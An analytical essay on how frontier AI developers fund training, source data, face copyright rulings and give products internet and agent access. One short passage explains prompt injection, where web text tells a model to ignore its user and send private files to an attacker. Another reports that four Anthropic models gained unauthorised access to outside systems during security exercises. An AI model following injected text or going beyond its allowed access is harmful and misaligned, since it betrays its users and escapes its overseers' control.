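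To pay its bills from restricted sales, Anthropic would need very large payments from each customer. If it had 200 customers, each would have to pay about $350 million to cover the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. A few customers do spend that much. Anthropic's five largest paid an average of about $1.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But two of the largest are widely thought to be Microsoft and SpaceX, according to The New Republic. Both sell AI tools to their own customers, so their spending also depends on wide use.

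A higher price doesn't make up for the revenue lost by limiting release. Mythos Preview cost 2.5 times as much per token as Fable 5, so it would have to sell 40% of Fable 5's volume to bring in the same revenue. The two hundred organisations with access are unlikely to use that much.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need these capabilities, and that it was working as quickly as it could towards general access. It added that nobody had yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough. A week later it released Fable 5 with new safeguards that required less precision because they sent whole categories of request to a weaker model, including some harmless requests.

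Sceptics saw the restriction as marketing from the start. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology* points to scarcity and premium pricing, and notes that in 2019 OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, then released it in stages that year. The restricted sale was a step towards a wide one, whether Anthropic's motive was safety, marketing or both.

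Developers have since settled on selling a model widely while restricting some of its functions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted customers, run on the same underlying model, and Fable's safeguards activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. OpenAI reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers, governments and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It has also restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. These arrangements suggest that a developer can withhold its most dangerous capabilities from most customers without losing much ordinary business, but they don't show that it could do without those customers.

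One commercial advantage of restricted sales is that a government may allow them when it won't allow a wide release. Days after the June launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models. By 27 June the government had cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The controls ended weeks later.

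### Using the model inside the company

A developer can also keep a model to itself and use it to speed up its own research. Thezvi reads this as the core of Anthropic's business plan, in which Claude helps build better versions of Claude, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals otherwise. Internal use brings in no money directly, so its value has to come from lower costs or better products.

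An AI developer that used its models only to lower its own costs wouldn't save enough to pay for its computing. Anthropic, for example, has about 5,300 employees. If its models did the work of another 5,300 people who would each have cost $1 million a year, the company would save $5.3 billion, less than a tenth of its computing payments for the year to September 2027.

Better products could be worth far more, but the developer still has to sell them. With enough cash, it could use one model to build the next and sell only the second. It could also sell what the model produces, such as new drugs or software, without ever selling access to the model. Anthropic's revenue still comes mainly from selling access to its models, through subscriptions and usage, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*.

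Internal use is also expensive when chips are scarce. Anthropic expects its growth to be limited "principally by the availability of compute", so research that takes chips away from paying customers is worth the lost sales only if it is expected to bring a large gain later.

Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from some dangers. Strangers can't use it to plan attacks, and rivals can't train their own models on its answers. But outsiders also lose most of their ways to find out what the model can do. Anthropic had outside testers attack Fable 5 before its release, and afterwards any customer, researcher or journalist could try it. For an internal model, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish, what it must legally report, and leaks. Hindustan Times reported that Mythos became known before its announcement because an error had left descriptions of it in publicly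 accessible data.

A company that uses its model only internally may also learn less about it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some capabilities may become apparent only after deployment, and a few thousand employees will probably discover fewer of them than millions of users would. Internal use can also still pose some danger to outsiders. Four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises, because the testing environment had internet access by mistake.

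### Subsidy from another business

Google and Meta can pay for frontier AI with revenue from advertising and, in Google's case, cloud computing. Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity give a rough idea of what their AI laboratories cost. In 2025, OpenAI's computing cost just under $10,000 for the equivalent of one H100 chip. At that rate, Google DeepMind's capacity would cost about $15 billion a year and Meta's about $10 billion. Google's true cost is probably lower, because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

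Subsidies from a parent company can therefore cover the cost of frontier AI, although the laboratories have to compete with the rest of the company for chips. Google says that about half of its machine learning computing goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In mid-2025 Meta split its chips about equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, but it has since given frontier AI more priority.

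Even these companies are running short of spare profit. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the expansion. In October 2026, Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from new shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). As a parent company relies more on new investors to pay for AI, its position becomes more like Anthropic's.

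Google and Meta also release AI products widely, even though they could afford not to. Google sells Gemini to businesses through its cloud, and Meta's Muse agent reached the top of Apple's App Store within days of its September launch. A better model can also pay for itself by improving advertising or search, without either company selling access to it. This is still wide commercial use, because those services have billions of users, even if those users didn't choose the model.

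### Renting out computing capacity

SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, earns most of its AI revenue by renting computing capacity to other developers. Its AI revenue rose more than ninefold to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026). At that rate, it would earn about $30 billion a year, well above what OpenAI spent on computing in 2025. Some of this revenue comes from other products, including Cursor, a programming tool SpaceX bought.

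SpaceX is spending more on AI than it earns from it. Its capital expenditure on AI was $16.4 billion in the same quarter, and the company as a whole paid out $10.0 billion more cash than it took in. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* forecasts that SpaceX will need more outside money within six months, though it could fund itself by 2028 under optimistic assumptions.

The rental business may be very profitable while chips are scarce. SpaceX's finance chief said new capacity pays for itself in less than a year, and Musk said old H100 chips now rent for more than they did when new, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. Both men have an interest in encouraging investors. SpaceX prefers short contracts at close to current market prices, so its income would fall quickly if the shortage ended.

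One customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the quarter, and Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. That is about $5.0 billion, the same amount Anthropic spent on short-term computing in those three months, so the two figures may be largely the same money. Anthropic can afford it because it sells Claude to thousands of businesses. SpaceX can pay for much of its computing without selling Grok widely, but only because the companies that rent computing from it sell their own models widely. The whole industry couldn't fund itself this way, because some companies have to be the ones renting.

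Renting out chips also leaves SpaceX with fewer for its own models. Musk said the company had tried to rent chips elsewhere for some of its inference, to free capacity for training, but found none available.

### Public and philanthropic money

Donations paid for OpenAI's early research. Its first backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, but OpenAI said in 2024 that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. That total of around $135 million would have paid for about ten days of the R&D compute that OpenAI used in 2024.

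Public funding has also paid for models that cost far less than today's frontier models. BigScience, an international research project, trained its BLOOM model in 2022 on a French public supercomputer, using a computing grant it valued at about €3 million.

A rich state could afford much more. The $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes for the year to September 2027 is less than a tenth of annual US defence spending. A government could also accept security or scientific knowledge as its return instead of sales revenue. The difficulty is political, because legislators would have to keep voting for tens of billions of dollars a year for something that private investors are willing to fund. If the government kept the models secret for security reasons, the public would know as little about them as about a company's internal models, although legislators or official auditors might know more.

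### Which companies need wide release

Premise 3 fits independent companies that intend to lead, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They can withhold dangerous functions, and those with enough cash can delay a release for months. But within two or three years they need more revenue than a few hundred customers are likely to provide, unless investors give them far more money. For Anthropic, wide release mainly means selling to thousands of businesses, and individual users help it win those customers.

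Google and Meta can fund frontier AI without wide commercial release while their other profits last, and a well-funded government project could do the same. SpaceX needs some company's models to sell widely, but not necessarily its own.

A follower could manage with far fewer customers than a leader. To cover its $141 million of R&D compute, MiniMax would need about $700,000 a year from each of 200 customers, while Anthropic would need $350 million from each. The follower would still have to persuade customers to pay that much for a model that isn't the best available, which would be easier if it specialised in something the leaders neglect.

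## What data training needs and where it comes from

According to premise 4, wide commercial use needs broad data and internet access. Much of the data claim can be checked with arithmetic, because researchers have measured how much text a model of a given size should be trained on and estimated how much text exists.

### Why larger training runs need more data

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly its weights. A developer with more computing power can use it to train a model with more parameters, to train on more text, or both. Adding only parameters brings less and less benefit, because a large network with little to read starts to memorise its text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Text comes in tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word, and the compute for a training run is roughly:

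compute in FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

The best-known rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

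N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grows, so enlarging the model without adding data doesn't reduce the third term.

For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when αA ÷ Nᵅ equals βB ÷ Dᵝ. At that point, shifting a little compute between parameters and tokens doesn't lower the loss. Because the measured values of α and β are close, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is almost the same at every scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the algebra. If both exponents are about 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A, the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter.

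Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60%.

At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute equals 120 × N², where N is the number of parameters. The run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP whose cost was worked out earlier should therefore train a model with about 2 trillion parameters on about 41 trillion tokens. Under this rule, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so if training compute grows fivefold a year, developers need about 2.2 times as much text each year.

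### How practice has departed from the rule

The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer that expects many customers can save money by training a smaller model on far more text. Wide commercial use therefore increases the demand for data even when the training budget stays the same. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

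Another change is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. The compute formula then includes only the active parameters, so the ratio depends on whether one counts all parameters or only the active ones. The table uses data collected by Epoch AI, except for V4-Pro, whose size comes from DeepSeek and token count from The Decoder.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
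|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B, 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B, 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | about 16 trillion | 16 | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 33 trillion | about 21 | about 670 |

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, reaching about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio by 2025. At that ratio, about 400 tokens per active parameter, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 183 trillion tokens, compared with 41 trillion at the Chinchilla ratio.

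The figure for today's largest models is probably between the two. Extra training takes less compute on a small model than on a large one, which may be why Llama 3.1-405B stayed much closer to the rule than the smaller Llama 3.1 models. Some compute also goes to reinforcement learning, which doesn't use up a stock of text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their token counts, so outsiders can't check this.

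Better data can partly replace more data or a bigger model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters that roughly matches the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro in DeepSeek's own tests, and attributes this partly to better selection of training data.

### How much human text there is

The standard estimate of how much text the searchable web contains comes from researchers at Epoch AI, in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised). They used the size of Google's index to estimate that the searchable web has about 250 billion pages. They put the average page at 7,000 bytes of plain text, with about four bytes to a token. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimated a total of about 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

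Much of that text is junk, and the researchers assumed that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it after removing duplicates. But a model can learn from the same text several times, so they multiplied the supply by up to five. In a summary of the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens. They expected training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, or a year earlier if developers trained models at five times the Chinchilla ratio.

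Their first forecast, in 2022, was that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It was wrong mainly because they counted only books, papers, similar collections and a limited amount of web text as high-quality. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such collections, and that repeating data did little harm the first few times. The error is a reason to be cautious about the new dates, which also depend on how good developers become at using text.

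By 2026 developers had not visibly run out of data. The largest disclosed training set in early 2024 was about 15 trillion tokens, and V4-Pro's is 33 trillion. That is growth of about 1.5-fold a year, compared with the 2.4-fold historical rate in the forecast. Starting from 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026, training sets would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028 at the faster rate and around the end of 2031 at the slower one. The forecast range therefore still looks reasonable, although a closed developer may already be training on much more data.

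The supply grows far more slowly. Online text increases by about 7% a year, Epoch AI's director told Semafor. The shortage is worse in some languages. Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government has a plan running to 2028 to build national datasets.

Repeating training data helps only up to a point. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models many times on the same 100 million tokens. A 257-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.88 with ordinary settings and 3.42 with much stronger weight decay, which makes memorising harder by discouraging large weights. But the penalty for limited unique text grew with model size, which the Chinchilla formula doesn't predict. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts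 models, a design many of the largest models now use, overfit more to repeated data. Both papers used models hundreds of times smaller than frontier models, so the size of these effects at the frontier is uncertain.

### Where developers get data

Most of the text comes from web crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save copies. Common Crawl, a free archive, has collected more than 250 billion pages, so a developer can get much of the web for little more than the cost of storing and filtering it. Filtering removes duplicates, spam and other low-quality text. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, a model performed best when trained on only the top 10% of the original pages.

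Websites can ask crawlers to stay away, put pages behind a login or block crawlers. Some sites say developers don't always comply. A group of Canadian news publishers claimed in October 2026 that Anthropic had broken their terms of service and bypassed technical protections, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. Reddit has also sued Anthropic, and in September a court narrowed that case to contract and competition claims. Anthropic disputes the allegations in both cases.

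Licences give a developer lawful access to archives that it can't crawl, such as news databases or a forum's full history. Fortune (2024) reported that technology companies had begun paying for high-quality sources. In 2024 the leading laboratories still spent very little on data compared with compute, according to Villalobos and colleagues, who expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Owners can refuse even a developer that is willing to pay. Thomson Reuters, for example, declined to license its legal database to ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that wanted to compete with it.

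Books offer long, edited text that the web often lacks. Anthropic bought printed books, scanned them and destroyed the paper copies. If buying and scanning a book costs $20, half a million books cost $10 million. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $5.7 million an hour, so it would spend the same amount on computing in a little under two hours.

Experts write material that the public web lacks, such as worked medical cases, or set the standards for producing it. The Chinese newspaper article *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) reports that the revenue of Snorkel AI, which sells finished training sets, grew 18-fold in a year and its valuation passed $3.5 billion. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying a New York cancer hospital's patient records, and Snorkel's software applied them. The specialists also labelled 3,200 real records by hand to check the results. The resulting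 model was 93% accurate.

Experts can't replace the web as a source of text, though. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Developers make synthetic data by using models to rewrite web pages more clearly, invent exercises, and write answers for another model to copy. The main cost is computing. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year, so generating enough text isn't the difficulty.

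A reinforcement-learning environment is a practice setting, such as a copy of an office program or a code repository, with tasks and an automatic check on the result. The model makes its own training data by attempting the tasks. The developer pays people to build the tasks and pays for the computing to run many attempts. According to Villalobos and colleagues, Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on the forecast of text running out, left Epoch AI to help lead Mechanize, a start-up that builds such environments.

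### Whether synthetic data degrades models

Researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and Toronto found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models stopped reflecting the original data within a few generations and began to produce nonsense. They called this model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, according to *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, an article about the work in the Korean newspaper 아시아경제.

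For example, suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If that happens, a new model trained only on those documents would learn nothing about it, and neither would any model trained on the new model's output. Keeping the original documents in the training data prevents this loss.

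Developers normally keep their human text, so the experiment doesn't closely match what they do. Villalobos and colleagues report that mixing human and synthetic data reduces the damage, and that synthetic data works well where software can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, a system that solves geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples. Villalobos and colleagues found less evidence that synthetic data works in subjects where answers are hard to check.

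Later results are more favourable to synthetic text. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a blog post, cites a project that reported training 7.7 times faster after systematically rephrasing web documents. The post argues for more spending on data, and a gain from rephrasing human text doesn't show that models can do without human text. DeepSeek removed batches of machine-made text from V4's web data but trained the final model on the outputs of its own specialist models. This fits the other evidence that synthetic text is useful when a developer controls and checks it, but harmful when it replaces human text or enters the corpus unnoticed.

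### What the courts have allowed

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Three rulings apply this test to AI training.

| Case | Date | Material | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | 23 June 2025 | Books | Training was fair use, and so was scanning purchased books, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
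| Kadrey v. Meta | 25 June 2025 | Books | Training was fair use on the evidence that thirteen authors presented |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | 29 September 2026 | 2,243 summaries of legal points | Training a rival search tool was not fair use |

Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). It doesn't protect Anthropic from claims about other works, future conduct or its models' outputs.

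If an average book has 100,000 words, those works contain about 60 billion tokens, or 0.15% of the 41 trillion in the worked example. At the same price per token, the whole corpus would cost nearly $1 trillion. A piracy settlement is a poor guide to the price of a licence, but this estimate shows why developers prefer to rely on fair use. Anthropic could afford the settlement, which equals about two weeks of its computing costs in the third quarter of 2026, but the same bill would have been more than ten times what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year.

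The ROSS ruling is the first by a federal appeals court, but ROSS's tool only found existing passages and wrote nothing new. The court expressly distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*. The judge in the Meta case warned that copying books to train AI will often be illegal, because AI-written books could flood the market for the originals.

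Much now depends on whether lost licence fees count as harm. The appeals court counted them, while both California judges did not, according to Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). One California judge called the argument circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already required the developer to pay one. If other courts follow the appeals court, each new licensing deal will strengthen the case that unlicensed training harms a real market. OpenAI asked a New York court on 4 September 2026 to rule that its training was fair use, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). That case was still pending in early November.

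### Users' conversations

Conversations show a developer what people ask for and where its model fails. A user who keeps rephrasing a question, for example, has probably been getting bad answers. A developer can also collect conversations from its own product without running a crawler or paying a licence fee, although its terms and privacy law must permit it to use them.

In August 2025 Anthropic began asking individual users whether it could train on their conversations, with the setting on by default. It said that if users agreed, it would keep their data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change didn't apply to business customers. OpenAI also trains on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but doesn't train on business customers' data by default.

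Businesses have reason to care what data a developer keeps, since their prompts can contain trade secrets. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi lists data-retention issues with Fable among the reasons Anthropic struggled against its rivals in the third quarter of 2026. Keeping data is different from training on it, but a developer can lose customers by demanding to do too much of either.

Private messages and closed social networks hold far more text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated about a quadrillion tokens in each, enough to delay a shortage by about a year and a half. They doubted that developers would use much of it, because that would seriously violate people's privacy and because rival companies control different parts of it.

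### A corpus is not a connection

Once a developer has its corpus, pre-training needs no internet connection, and even a very large corpus is easy to move. At four bytes a token, 41 trillion tokens take up about 164 terabytes and would fit on seven large hard drives. The crawler that collected the pages needed the internet, but it is a separate and much simpler program.

The same holds for most of the other sources. Scanned books and expert answers are files, and a reinforcement-learning environment can be a simulation on the developer's own machines. Collecting users' conversations requires a connection to users, but a model can answer messages without being able to open a web page. A stored corpus goes out of date, but a developer can update it by copying in newer text.

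Premise 4 is therefore false if it means that a model needs internet access because it needs broad data. Any argument for live access has to be based on what customers want the finished product to do.

### What broad data does to control

Broad data still affects developers' control over a model, because the model learns things nobody chose to teach it. Hoffmann and colleagues warned in 2022 that larger web datasets would contain more toxic language and private information. Reading 41 trillion tokens at 250 words a minute would take about a million people a year of full-time work, so developers have to rely on software filters, which can miss things. A model can also combine harmless facts from many documents into something dangerous.

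A developer can still choose to leave out whole subjects, such as virology, and accept a model that knows less biology. But customers in medicine would pay for that knowledge, which gives developers a commercial reason to include it. Leaving material out is easier than removing it later, because deleting a document from the corpus doesn't delete what a trained model has learned from it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to withdraw, retrain or modify models at significant expense if it discovers dangerous abilities after release, according to The New Republic.

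Outsiders know even less about what went into a model. DeepSeek's report on V4 names no specific datasets or licences, although the company releases the model's weights. Tramel's (2026) table of open models lists even the number of training tokens for xAI's Grok-1 as undisclosed. Copyright suits give developers another reason to disclose little, because a published list of sources would help future plaintiffs.

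User data also gives developers a reason to release models widely, even if they don't need the revenue. A developer with more users learns more about its model's failures, which helps it build a better model and attract more users. This incentive is probably weaker than revenue, particularly for Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses whose data it doesn't train on by default. Developers can also learn some of the same things by paying experts and testers. Keeping records of conversations can also improve control, because the developer can check them for misuse and for faults that its own tests missed.

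## Why commercial products are given internet access, and what follows

A model can learn from its corpus without a live connection, so premise 4's claim about internet access must depend on what customers want from the finished product. A model with no connection can draft an email or explain a contract, but it can't check today's exchange rate or book a flight, and some customers will pay more for a product that can.

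### A scale of access

Products differ in how much of the outside world a model can reach while it runs.

| Access | What the buyer gains | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed model, which sees only what the user gives it | Answers and drafts based on what it learned in training | Very little, because the model affects the world only through its user |
| Stored copy of the web | Sources to check, and facts too obscure for the model to have learned | Little more, because the developer can inspect the copy |
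| Live reading | Current news, prices and documents | Knowing in advance what the model will read |
| Acting on outside sites | Finished tasks, such as a booking or a published page | The ability to undo mistakes, because nobody can unsend a message |
| A customer's passwords and permissions | Work inside the customer's own email, code and records | Knowing what the model can reach, because the customer decides that |

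Live reading exposes the model to text written by strangers. A web page can contain instructions for the model to ignore its user and do something else, an attack known as prompt injection. Live reading is more dangerous when the developer also lets the model act. If the model can only read, the attack usually results in a wrong answer, but if it also has access to the customer's email, the attack could make it send private files to the attacker.

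Reading and acting overlap on the internet, because a system has to send a request to somebody else's computer to load a page, and some requests change things there. A developer that wants a read-only product has to restrict what the model sends as well as what it is supposed to do.

The scale measures how far a model can reach, which is only part of control. An open-weight model on an offline computer can't reach anything beyond that computer, but its developer can't correct it or switch it off. An agent running on the developer's servers may have a customer's passwords, but the developer can watch it and can stop it if somebody notices a problem in time.

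### How products moved up the scale

ChatGPT had no web access when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, yet it reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months. A product can therefore become widely used without internet access. But most of those users paid nothing, so the example doesn't refute premise 3, which is about products that earn enough to satisfy funders.

In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT read web pages, run code and use other companies' services. The code ran in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep mistakes from doing harm outside it. OpenAI switched browsing off that July because it sometimes reproduced the full text of pages against their owners' wishes. It brought browsing back in September.

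Anthropic introduced computer use in October 2024, which lets a model view screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard, so it can use almost any program designed for people. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, worked similarly in a web browser and asked users to take over when a site required a password.

Claude Code, which Anthropic made widely available in May 2025, works on the customer's own files and can run programs there. By default it asks for permission before many actions, but users can turn most of those requests off. Anthropic has since added Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

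Claude Code was bringing in more than $200 million a year by July 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). By December its run rate had passed $1 billion, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*. That was probably at least a tenth of Anthropic's total, which had been below $9 billion in November.

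Agents' full share of revenue is larger, because other companies also build agents on Claude. One of them, Cursor, had annualised revenue of $500 million by June 2025, though it also used other developers' models. In 2025 Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Neither figure separates agent use from ordinary questions and answers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the growth in 2026 to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Agents are clearly a major source of revenue and may be the largest, but these figures aren't detailed enough to confirm that.

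Charging by usage also gives developers a reason to prefer agents. Suppose a question takes 2,000 tokens, while an agent fixes a software fault in 50 steps and reads 40,000 tokens at each one, or 2 million in total. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5 in June 2026. At that price, the question costs 2 cents and the repair costs $20, before any discount for text the agent reads repeatedly. A customer may think $20 is cheap for a repair that would have taken an engineer all afternoon.

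### The argument that agents beat tools

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building advanced AI as a tool rather than an agent. A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, whereas an agent carries the action out itself. Programmers can usually separate choosing an action from carrying it out, so Karnofsky thought they could get most of the benefit of a very capable system without letting it act.

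The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this arrangement would not last. He starts from the claim that people want results. Someone who asks for directions wants to get there, and someone who asks for advice on shares wants the profit. The demand for Claude Code supports this, since programmers could already ask a chatbot for code and paste it in themselves. But people don't want to hand over every decision. A patient, for example, may want to hear the options before anyone books an operation.

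Gwern also argues that human approval slows a system down. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1 ÷ h times faster. In Gwern's example, a person causes half of the delay in a trading program's decisions, so the program can never run more than twice as fast. If an agent works for 54 minutes and a person takes 6 more to check the result, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, however fast the agent gets.

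How much this matters depends on the value of speed. A few milliseconds can decide who makes a profit in share trading, while a hospital loses little by waiting ten minutes for a doctor to approve a change in treatment. A company can require approval only for steps that are hard to undo, which keeps most of the speed.

Gwern also argues that human checks become less useful as systems improve. In contests where people played chess with computer help, strong players at first added a lot. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. This is good evidence for chess, where the computer is given the complete rules and goal, but in most office work the person checking has information that the system may lack, such as what the customer meant or who has permission to see a file.

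The essay's most ambitious claim is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose what to read, how long to think and which outside resources to consult. It can also act just like a tool by choosing not to act, so in principle it should never do worse than one. Gwern adds that the agent must have learned when acting doesn't help. Otherwise it can do worse than a tool, because it has more ways to go wrong.

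This claim gives only limited support to the case for internet access, because many of the choices Gwern describes happen inside the computation, such as which part of an input to concentrate on or which examples to train on. Reasoning models partly support his claim, since reinforcement learning has trained them to spend longer on hard problems, but they can do that without internet access. Most of their knowledge still comes from pre-training on a fixed corpus.

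The last step in Gwern's argument is that companies using agents will beat companies using tools, so even cautious companies will switch. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that developers are making AI more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Gwern accepted that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together might slow or stop the change in some fields, but he thought the pressure would remain.

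Ten years later, Gwern's general prediction looks right. The leading developers moved from systems that answer questions to systems that take actions, and customers paid for the new systems. But an agent doesn't need unlimited access to be useful. Trading programs buy and sell without human approval, yet their owners can restrict them to certain markets and amounts. The competitive argument explains why buyers want agents, but not how much access those agents need outside the buyer's own systems.

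### Buyers who want less access

Some organisations choose to use AI without internet access. In 2024 Microsoft supplied US intelligence agencies with a version of GPT-4 on a network cut off from the public internet. The agencies gave up live information in return for secrecy. In 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full $200 million is about 0.3% of what Anthropic has to pay for computing in the year to September 2027, so contracts of that size couldn't fund a frontier developer.

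Hospitals and banks have similar concerns about confidential records. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston gave its staff a private version of GPT-4 in an environment designed to protect patient data. JPMorgan restricted employees' use of ChatGPT in 2023 and later gave them access to outside models through its own portal.

These buyers mainly want to stop information from leaving, but they may still want the model to do a great deal inside their own systems. A hospital agent with no internet connection but permission to change prescriptions could do more harm than a chatbot that can read the web. Limiting internet access therefore protects outsiders better than it protects the customer.

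A customer can go further and run an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face did so in July 2026, when it used its own open-source models to investigate a break-in by an AI agent, according to OpenAI (2026). A company investigating a break-in has good reason to keep the evidence in-house.

Running a model this way can be affordable. Renting eight data-centre chips at $2 an hour each, the rate used in earlier examples, would cost about $140,000 a year, although the customer would also need people to maintain them. Much of that money goes to the chip supplier, and the developer of a free model may get nothing, so this market does little to fund frontier training.

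Paid agents on closed networks are a stronger challenge to premise 4. A bank's coding agent uses about as many tokens whether or not it can browse the web, because most of what it reads is the bank's own code. The developer can still charge for those tokens. The agent needs software packages and manuals from outside, but the bank can keep approved copies. For this kind of work, an agent needs access to the customer's systems much more than it needs the open internet.

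Other profitable work does need a live connection. An agent that compares suppliers, follows the news or books travel can't work from last month's copy of the web. Premise 4 is therefore true of products like these, but not of all commercial AI.

### Connections in training and testing

Developers also connect models to the internet before releasing them. A developer that plans to sell a model for online research has a reason to train it on that task, and the live web is the most realistic setting for that training. A stored copy of the web works for some training tasks, but someone has to build and update it.

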